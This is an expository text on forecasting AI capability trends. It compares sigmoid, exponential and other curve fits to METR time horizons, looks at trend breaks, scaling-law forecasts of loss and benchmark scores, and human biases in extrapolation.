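The choice of curve can change a forecast by years, while most of the statistical biases described so far change it by weeks or months. Past data constrain a curve only over the period they cover, so curves that almost match during that period can diverge quickly afterwards.

S-shaped curves show why. A sigmoid, or logistic curve, with a ceiling of K has the formula

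h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r sets the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when h is growing fastest and has reached half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection later by ln(10)/r leaves that exponential unchanged. For a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, the delay is only about 14 months, so early data cannot distinguish a ceiling of one week from a ceiling of ten weeks. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a sigmoid to its time horizons. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and with only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

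### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the 50 percent horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had measured horizons of 91 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after. Since a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection, these horizons imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

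The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But this comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes, which Ge and colleagues minimized when fitting their curve. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts equally for every model. In minutes, predicting half of GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes adds 7 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting half of GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 4,700, so the newest models largely determine the shape of the sigmoid.

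Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they also warn that they judged the curves on the same data they used to fit them. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

They also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

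Here "base" is the capability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is the contribution of training it to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own sigmoid, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. Because the components multiply, one can grow quickly as the other levels off, and their product can look exponential until both have leveled off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, the horizon would then level off.

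Later models soon passed the simple sigmoid's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the sample, had a measured horizon of 289 minutes, though its 95 percent range ran from 109 to 1,225. About two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and it now estimates that model's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was well above 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Correcting for noise in METR's task lengths would not bring Opus 4.6's horizon below the ceiling.

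The two-component model is harder to reject because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially five months after the predicted inflection for reasoning. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment.

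Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the sigmoid paper to repeated forecasts that solar power deployment or falling birth rates were about to level off. It accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but argues that someone who knows nothing else about a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

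T / (T + t).

Counting from 2019, this gives a 22 percent chance that the trend in AI capability ends within two years, but someone who thinks the current trend is only two years old would get 50 percent. Knowledge of what drives the trend, such as planned data centers, should also change the estimate.

### Four curves with nearly the same fit

A LessWrong analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares four curves using one statistical model of the individual task results. The statistical model estimates each AI model's ability on a scale where the first curve, a straight line over time, means exponential growth in the horizon. The other three are a quadratic and a power law, which can both accelerate, and a saturating curve with a ceiling. The latest AI model in the data is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

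The four curves fit about equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual results, were all about 0.067. A second score, which adds up how well each curve predicts individual results left out of the fit, differed by at most about 6 points. Each AI model attempted many tasks but provides only one point on the trajectory, so even thousands of task results are weak evidence about the trajectory's shape.

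The forecasts differ much more. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50 percent horizon of one month and when it reaches one of 125 years. The 125-year level is associated with fully automated coding in one prominent forecast.

| Curve | One month | 95% range | 125 years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
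| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

The ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known. The analysis also calculates each range as if its curve were right, so no range includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. The analyst then added the older models, but the scores still differed by only about 3 points. The older models added a visible bend that none of the smooth curves fit well. The analyst also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the date assumed at the start.

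Errors in the human task times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of handling these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error could still raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of growth.

| Source of error | Approximate size |
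|---|---|
| Luck of the top scorer among five equal models | 5 weeks |
| Noise in METR's task lengths (Opus 4.6) | 12 weeks |
| Systematic error in human task times | 5 months |
| Noisy compute estimates, frontier models only | 1 year |
| Exponential or quadratic, one-month horizon | 10 months |
| Exponential or quadratic, 125-year horizon | 2 years 7 months |
| Exponential or saturating, either horizon | no limit |

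The gap between curves grows with the distance of the forecast. Over shorter distances, attenuation from noisy compute estimates can rival it.

### When progress speeds up

A straight line can also be wrong because the trend has already changed. Epoch AI looked for such a change in its capability index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record when they appeared. The line that best fit those records bends in April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an acceleration Epoch AI puts at 90 percent. Epoch AI also found a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons around October 2024.

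The bent line did better on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, it did better on one score in 90 percent of samples and on the other in about 80 percent. The size and timing of the speed-up are less certain. The 90 percent range for the ratio of the two slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the date of the bend was March 2023 to August 2024.

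A small calculation shows what happens to a forecaster who ignores such a bend. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 16 points a year, with no random scatter at all. Developers release models at a steady rate, and the forecaster fits a straight line to the first four years. By symmetry, the fitted slope is the average of the two rates, and the line is

score = 12 × year − 4.

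The line's forecast for the end of year 4 is 44, but the true score is 48. By year 6 the forecast is 68 and the true score is 80. The line doesn't reach 80 until year 7, a year late.

| Fitted curve | R² | Forecast for year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.973 | 68 |
| Quadratic | 0.998 | 96 |
| Line with a bend at year 2 | 1.000 | 80 |

This example has no noise, so the shortfall at the top is not regression to the mean, although it looks similar, and collecting more models from the same four years would not help. The straight line is also too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is a different pattern from the one outcome-conditional shrinkage produces. A forecaster can check for this by plotting the residuals against release date. If the curve is right, they should show no pattern.

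The pattern is easy to miss in real data because the bend adds a standard deviation of only 2.3 points to the residuals, less than half the 5 points of ordinary scatter assumed in earlier examples. A forecaster can also overcorrect. The quadratic fits the first four years almost perfectly, but its forecast for year 6 is 16 points too high because it extends a single speed-up indefinitely. Epoch AI compared its bent line only with a straight one, not with smooth exponential growth, so its analysis does not show whether the index will keep accelerating.

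The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

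However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes more recent evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, even a line that bends in 2024 is now too shallow for Anthropic's models.

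### Ceilings, trees and logarithms

Three common modelling choices can also compress forecasts at the high end.

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent. If the log-odds of a correct answer start at −3 and rise by 1.5 a year, the scores in successive years will be about 5, 18, 50, 82 and 95 percent. The annual gain falls from 32 points to 13 in the last year, which looks like a slowdown even though the log-odds are still rising at the same rate. Converting the scores back to log-odds shows this steady rise, unless faulty questions make a perfect score impossible.

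Tree-based methods have a different ceiling. A decision tree sorts cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each group. A random forest averages many such trees, so it cannot predict a score higher than the highest in its training data. In the earlier example, capability rises by 10 points a year and the forecaster has 20 models from years 0 to 4. If the last group contains the five newest models, the tree predicts about 36 for year 6, when the true trend is at 60, and the same for year 60. XGBoost can slightly exceed the training range, but its forecasts are also flat beyond the latest date in the data. One remedy is to fit a trend line first and use trees only to predict deviations from it.

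Logarithms cause a subtler problem. If forecasters fit a line to the logarithm of the horizon and convert the result back to hours, they get the median horizon, not the mean. When the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with standard deviation σ,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is higher than the median because an error of one doubling upward adds more hours than an error of one doubling downward removes. Suppose the median forecast is 40 hours and σ is 0.69, or one doubling. The mean is then about 51 hours, 27 percent higher. With a σ of two doublings, the mean is about 105 hours. The σ for a future model includes uncertainty about the trend as well as ordinary scatter, so the gap between mean and median widens as the forecast moves further ahead.

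The median is the right figure for the horizon a model has an even chance of exceeding. The mean is right for estimating an average or a total, such as the expected harm when harm grows in proportion to the horizon. Estimating the chance of crossing a dangerous threshold requires the whole distribution.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

Critics object that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Epoch AI's index assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and benchmark scores, and a different S-shape could fit the scores about as well while stretching parts of the scale. The same growth can also be exponential in one unit and linear in another. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but only about a tenth as large as the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 when measured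 in doublings.

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

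This makes the recent speed-up look larger. Between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record horizon rose from about 5 to 30 minutes, doubling roughly every eight months. It then rose to 289 minutes with Opus 4.5, doubling roughly every four months even though each doubling in that range was harder. A different scale could make the speed-up look smaller. If the harder tests introduced since 2024 separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress would appear to accelerate. The index and the time horizons could share this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

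The choice of tasks matters too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that popular extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons predicted from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months of growth at METR's recent rate. A forecast that is too low for METR's test tasks can therefore still be far too high for work inside an AI company.

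But the objection does not affect forecasts of when a model will first pass a particular test. If a curve reaches a horizon of 167 hours in September 2028, it does so whether the axis shows hours, doublings or any other scale that keeps the models in the same order. A forecast can still be ten months too late, and the four fitted curves still give different dates, whichever of these scales is used. Claims that progress has doubled in speed do depend on the scale, including the comparison of slopes in Anthropic's threshold. So does the decision to fit a straight line, since a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Forecasters can compare these choices by checking which would have best predicted later models.

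## Have statistical extrapolations come out too low?

Some statistical extrapolations have come out too low and others too high, and there are too few independent tests to show a general tendency. Three of four benchmark forecasts for the start of 2026 were too low. Forecasts of a model's loss have been off by a fraction of a percent, while one forecast of a benchmark score was 88 percentage points too high.

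### Testing for too much shrinkage

Regressing forecasts on outcomes cannot answer the question, because even ideal forecasts give a slope below 1. The right test swaps the two and regresses outcomes on forecasts. Economists call it the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, after Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who proposed it in 1969:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error.

If the forecasts need no correction, a is 0 and b is 1. If a forecaster then pulls each of these forecasts toward their average, keeping a fraction k of its distance from that average, b rises to 1/k, because recovering the original forecasts means dividing the remaining distances by k. For example, removing a fifth of each distance raises b to 1.25. A b below 1 means the forecasts are too spread out.

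Forecasts can also be too low without any shrinkage. If every forecast is too low by the same amount, b is still 1 and a equals that amount. The table compares the two errors for a capability index that stands at 100 and will rise by 10 points a year.

| Years ahead | Outcome | Forecast with a slope of 8 | Forecast 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 108 | 106 |
| 2 | 120 | 116 | 116 |
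| 3 | 130 | 124 | 126 |
| Value of b | | 1.25 | 1 |

The two forecasts for year 2 are identical, so one date is not enough to tell which fault is present. The right correction for later forecasts depends on the fault. A forecaster with a level error should add 4 points to every forecast, while one whose slope is too flat should add 2 points for each year ahead.

Forecasts of many benchmarks for the same date don't solve this problem, because they share one surprise. If a new training method raises every score that year, ten forecasts will be too low for a single reason. When the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average error as

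n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.7, ten benchmarks are worth 1.37 independent tests, and a hundred are worth only 1.42.

### Benchmark forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, researchers compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each method started from either a model's release date or its training compute, then predicted the score directly or through one of two intermediate measures. One was the first principal component, a single number that captures as much as possible of the differences between models across several benchmarks. The other was a chess-style Elo rating based on people's choices between two chatbots' answers.

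The researchers tested the methods on 38 existing models with an expanding window. They fitted each method to the earliest models, predicted the next group, added that group to the data and repeated the process, so no forecast could use later results.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Release date, then principal component, then benchmark | 8.2 points |
| Release date, then Elo rating, then benchmark | 9.5 points |
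| Training compute directly to benchmark | 11.9 points |

Going through an intermediate measure made the predictions more accurate, but these figures show only the size of the errors, not their direction. A method that was always 8 points too low would get the same figure as one that was 8 points too high half the time and 8 points too low the rest.

The researchers then used the Elo method to forecast what frontier models would achieve by January 2026. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities. Low elicitation means running the model inside a simple agent program, while high elicitation means running it inside the best one developers can build.

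Two of the benchmarks have results that allow a comparison. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions. All the outcomes in the table are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Outcome | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, low | 54% | 74% | 20 points too low |
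| SWE-Bench Verified, high | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, low | 55% | 82% | 27 points too low |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |

The 74 percent comes from the SWE-Bench team's tests with a minimal agent, and the other outcomes come from Anthropic. Anthropic did not use an especially simple setup for Cybench, so the 27-point error probably overstates how far the forecast was off. Several parallel attempts at each programming problem had raised an earlier Claude model's score to 82 percent, but using that score would reduce the one overestimate by only a point.

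The researchers also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. Scores depend heavily on how much time and how many attempts a model gets, so measuring how far the forecast was too high or too low would require a test under the same rules. METR's strong results for Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards suggest that 0.73 was not far too high.

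The misses don't look like regression to the mean. The four pairs in the table give a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope of about 0.1, which would mean that the forecasts were far too spread out. But four forecasts for one date, tested on one model, are too little evidence for that conclusion. The spread does point to a specific mistake, though. The researchers expected high elicitation to add 33 points on SWE-Bench Verified, and it added about 7. By then, developers had trained their models to work as agents, so a simple program around the model did nearly as well as high elicitation.

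The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out inference compute, the computation a model does while answering. Reasoning models, which use much more of it, were new at the time. Three of the four forecasts did turn out too low. The fourth was 87 percent, so it could have been too low by at most 13 points.

### A trend that became steeper

Extrapolating from past time horizons would also have produced a large underestimate. Until October 2024, the longest horizon doubled roughly every eight months. Extending that pace from the October 2024 record of 30 minutes gives a forecast of about 92 minutes for November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes that month, about three times the forecast. At the old pace, the horizon would not have reached 289 minutes until about December 2026, 13 months later than it did.

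The lower end of METR's range for the model was 109 minutes, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The main cause was the faster trend, not shrinkage. But the test benefits from hindsight, because it starts in October 2024, where Epoch AI later found a bend in the trend, and a forecast that starts at a known bend will always look bad. Someone who started a year later, with a doubling time of four months, would have done much better.

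### Forecasting loss

Laboratories have a better record when they extrapolate the loss of their own models, partly because they control the training method. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, published a forecast of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. The model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and needed 300 times less compute than the training run. The description gives the size of the error but not its direction.

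An error of 0.2 percent is larger than it sounds, because much of the loss cannot be removed. Suppose the final loss is 2.2, of which 1.7 would remain even with unlimited compute, and the exponent α is 0.05. Increasing compute 300-fold to reach that point should then lower the loss by about 0.17. A 0.2 percent error is 0.0044, which is just under 3 percent of that improvement and equivalent to misjudging the compute by about a fifth. This is still very accurate for a forecast that far beyond the data.

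Marin made another forecast in the spring of 2026, for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, in this case 16 billion out of 129 billion. As Liang (2026) described in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the team committed to a forecast loss of 2.252 before the run, which again used about 10²³ operations. The finished model's loss was lower, so the forecast was too pessimistic. But a team trying to beat its own forecast may find improvements during the run, so the result is not purely a test of the scaling law.

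Leaving out the irreducible loss E causes an error in the opposite direction. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits Marin's models both with and without this floor, and notes that a law without one predicts too low a loss at very large compute. Suppose the true law is

L = 1.7 + C^(−0.05)

where C is compute relative to the smallest run. Across the first hundredfold increase in compute, the loss falls from 2.70 to 2.49. A power law without a floor can pass through both points, and it misses the loss in between by no more than about 0.15 percent. After another thousandfold increase it predicts 2.21, when the true loss is 2.26. That is an error of about 2 percent, ten times as large as the limit Marin reported, and it makes the future model look too good.

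Poor tuning can also make forecasts too optimistic. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. It varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

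Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations work well for them. In a random search, 7.9 percent of combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries therefore have a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one. Poor tuning adds more to the loss of smaller models, which makes the improvement with size look too steep, whereas attenuation would make it look too shallow. A forecaster who extends that trend will expect too much of large models.

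The researchers don't report which way their own forecasts erred, but they show that random error grows quickly with distance from the data. They estimated the same law several times from separate samples of 128 runs. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the small models provided little information about E, the value where the loss levels off. Such a law can extrapolate successfully over one order of magnitude in model size and still be useless for predicting that value.

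### Why task scores are harder to predict

A benchmark score depends on more than the loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the steps from one to the other for multiple-choice questions. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question they calculated how closely the result followed training compute at every step:

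1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of all the text it could produce. The logarithm of this probability is the negative of the loss on that answer.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm in the first step was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. That share fell to about 40 percent after the second step and fell further after the third.

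The second step hurts the forecast most because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and three wrong answers 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. It gets the question right, with a rescaled probability of 0.50. A larger model raises the correct answer to 0.30, which improves its loss on that answer, but it also raises the most likely wrong answer to 0.35. The rescaled probability of the correct answer falls to 0.43, and the model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score would require a scaling law for the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

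Researchers have often recommended replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this did not restore the lost predictability, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities assigned to wrong answers. Their result explains why forecasts of task performance are noisy, but not why they would be too low, since the probability of a wrong answer can rise or fall as models grow.

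*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that standard S-shaped laws mispredicted task accuracy by an average of 3.56 percentage points, even when given each model's true loss. In one illustration, the laws predicted too high an accuracy for a 150-million-parameter model and too low an accuracy for one with a billion parameters. Excessive shrinkage or an S-curve of the wrong shape would produce this pattern, and one illustration is not enough to distinguish between them.

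### When small models score near zero

Forecasts of scores on difficult benchmarks can be too high or too low because small models score almost nothing. Suppose a small model answers 1 question out of 100 correctly, and a forecaster fits an S-curve to its score and the score of a second model with ten times the compute. The table shows what the curve predicts for a third model with a thousand times the compute of the second.

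| Second model's score | Forecast for the third model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 3% | 47% |
| 4% | 75% |

Luck alone could easily account for the difference between two correct answers and four. The forecaster cannot tell which of these predictions to believe, although the curve has the right shape.

Some real forecasts have come out too low. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of larger ones on three benchmarks. When they fitted a standard law to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, it underestimated the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 13 percentage points (the true score was 25.9 percent). Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error by only one point. But when they fitted the law to just the three smallest models, its prediction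 was too high.

The largest miss was also an overestimate. The standard law predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly every problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that model solved 12 percent. Low scores leave far more room for overestimates than for underestimates, since a forecast for a true score of 12 percent can be 88 points too high but only 12 points too low.

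Van Adrichem and colleagues reduced these errors by giving the models hints. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Small models then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints became more generous. The team fitted a single curve to all the results, in which accuracy depends on

σ(β₁ × scale + β₂ × hint level + β₃)

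with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting the hint level to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. In this formula, more help and a larger model have the same kind of effect, so hinted results from small models carry information about unhinted results from large ones.

Across all the model families tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The advantage would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because the main comparison included only cases where some models scored zero and others did not. The forecasts also needed several training runs at each size. On the Delphi series, the version that used a stronger model had an average error of 3.3 points with repeated runs but 10.2 with the original runs alone.

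Marin addresses the same problem differently. It first forecasts a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then converts that forecast to a benchmark score using results from other developers' models. Below about 10²¹ operations, the Delphi models' benchmark scores stay close to chance even as these probabilities improve.

### Does a law last from one year to the next?

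A law's predictions can also become too low as training methods improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates a boundary that 98 percent of models with a given amount of training compute should score below. It reports an average error of 2.2 percent on later models, which is the gap between that 98 percent and the share that actually scored below the boundary, not an error in predicted scores. If the actual share was 95.8 percent, the error would be 2.2 percentage points, even though about twice as many models as expected had exceeded the boundary. A boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 percent.

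The test compared later models only at compute levels the earlier models had already covered, so it shows whether a law lasts over time but not whether it holds for larger runs.

The clearest error in one direction was in mathematics, where the forecast was too low because the boundary kept rising. The same error was weaker on an instruction-following benchmark. For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers' estimate of the boundary rose between the beginning and end of their data from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics and from 15 to 52 percent on a broad test of knowledge. A forecast based only on model size would have missed both increases.

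### How many tests would settle the direction?

Very few of these results are forecasts published before the outcome was known. The benchmark forecasts for January 2026 were, and so were Marin's two forecasts of loss. The benchmark forecasts were mostly too low, and one loss forecast was too pessimistic. The direction of the other loss forecast's error was not reported. These results are weak evidence of underestimation. The tests on existing models contain large errors in both directions, and many of the tests reuse the same few model families.

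The standard error of the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope shows how much more evidence it would take to detect shrinkage. It is approximately

σ / (s√n)

where σ is the scatter of outcomes around the fitted line, s is the standard deviation of the forecasts and n is the number of independent tests. Suppose σ and s are both 10 points, and forecasters shrink their predictions by a fifth, which gives a true slope of 1.25. Putting that slope two standard errors above 1 would take 64 independent tests. If the forecasts covered a wider range, with a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 would be enough. Forecasters could widen the range by predicting scores for several dates, from a few months to several years ahead, but a surprise that lasts for years would still affect many of those forecasts at once.

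## Do human forecasters pull their predictions toward the middle?

Human forecasters pull some predictions toward the middle and make others too extreme. People who extend a rising trend by eye usually predict too small a rise, while people who predict from a single striking result tend to expect too much. Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were too high and others were too low. Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasts were too low, which fits a general underestimate of progress better than a pull toward the middle.

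### Predicting from a striking case

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked three groups of people to predict the grade averages of ten imaginary students. Every group saw the same ten percentile scores but was told they measured something different. The 32 people in the first group were told that the scores were the students' class ranks for grades, so they only had to convert one scale to another. The 37 in the second group were told that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, and that a student's result could change a lot with mood or a bad night's sleep. The 35 in the third group were told that the scores measured sense of humour and could not predict grades accurately.

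Under the z-score rule used for Galton's heights, predictions should vary less when the clue is weaker. But each extra percentile raised the predicted grade average by 0.030 points when the scores were grades and by 0.029 when they came from the unreliable concentration test, so people treated a noisy clue as if it were the outcome. When the scores measured sense of humour, the increase per percentile fell to 0.022 points, which would be right if humour had a correlation of about 0.7 with grades. Kahneman and Tversky considered that reduction too small.

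Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board made the same mistake when they predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer school. They knew that such predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 with the actual grades. With a correlation of 0.3, the predictions should have varied 30 percent as much as the grades. Instead, the two distributions were almost identical, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

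Kahneman and Tversky explain that people predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence, so they expect a student with an outstanding score to be outstanding. Practice can weaken this habit. Ganzach (2009), in *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions*, reviewed experiments in which people made many predictions and learned the result after each one. When the display encouraged people to match their predictions to the evidence, the predictions began too extreme and moved toward the correct slope over the session. Someone who forecasts AI benchmarks once a year gets far less practice.

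People also make the opposite error. Kahneman and Tversky note that people avoid extreme answers in many tasks, even when only converting numbers from one scale to another. Their experiments cancel out this habit by comparing groups that share it, but a real forecast contains both errors.

### Extending a trend by eye

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

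Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that most people in the 1975 experiments used only about a fifth of the true growth exponent when they saw numbers, and about 4 percent of it when they saw a graph. In their example, an index goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it should reach 22,026 five years later. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 each year and expects about 400.

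Students forecast more accurately when Timmers and Wagenaar gave them falling series instead of rising ones. With falling series, the typical student used more than half of the exponent, and about a quarter of the students were accurate. More data did not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with an advanced education in mathematics underestimate exponential growth.

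Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend by eye should therefore do better on a logarithmic axis, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

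Ordinary trends produce a milder version of the error. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 business students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and graphical presentation. The students' forecasts responded to trends differently from a simple regression, and their confidence intervals widened too little when the data were noisier. Harvey and Reimers, in *Trend Damping*, write that people's forecasts lie below upward trends and above downward ones. They also describe an opposite error, in which forecasts stay too close to the latest data point and don't return far enough toward the average of the series.

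One person can make both errors at once. In the earlier example, the capability trend rises 10 points a year and reaches 40 in year 4, but the newest model scores 50. Suppose a forecaster starts from that model's score and expects gains of only 8 points a year. The forecast for year 6 is 66, but the trend will be at 60. The two errors cancel in year 9, and by year 14 the forecast is 10 points too low. The same two errors can therefore make short-range forecasts too high and long-range ones too low.

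*Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, points out that real trends often weaken, so damping can improve long-range forecasts while making short-range ones worse. But damping leads to larger errors when a trend gets steeper, as AI progress did in 2024.

### Averaging people's probabilities

An average of many people's probabilities can be too close to 50 percent even if each person reasons perfectly. Suppose five people start at 50 percent on whether a model will pass some test this year. Each then learns a different, independent fact that favours "yes" by odds of 7 to 3, and so each says 70 percent. The average is also 70 percent. But anyone who knew all five facts would multiply the odds together:

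(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, or 98.6 percent.

Noise also pulls high forecasts toward the middle, because probabilities near 100 percent have little room to rise. If the right answer is 90 percent, the odds are 9 to 1. Someone who overstates those odds ninefold says 98.8 percent, and someone who understates them ninefold says 50 percent. The average of the two forecasts is 74 percent.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50 percent. A common formula is

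extremized probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the average and a is a number greater than 1. This raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, an average of 70 percent becomes 84 percent, and the noisy pair's 74 percent becomes 89 percent, close to the right answer. The five people with independent facts would need a = 5.

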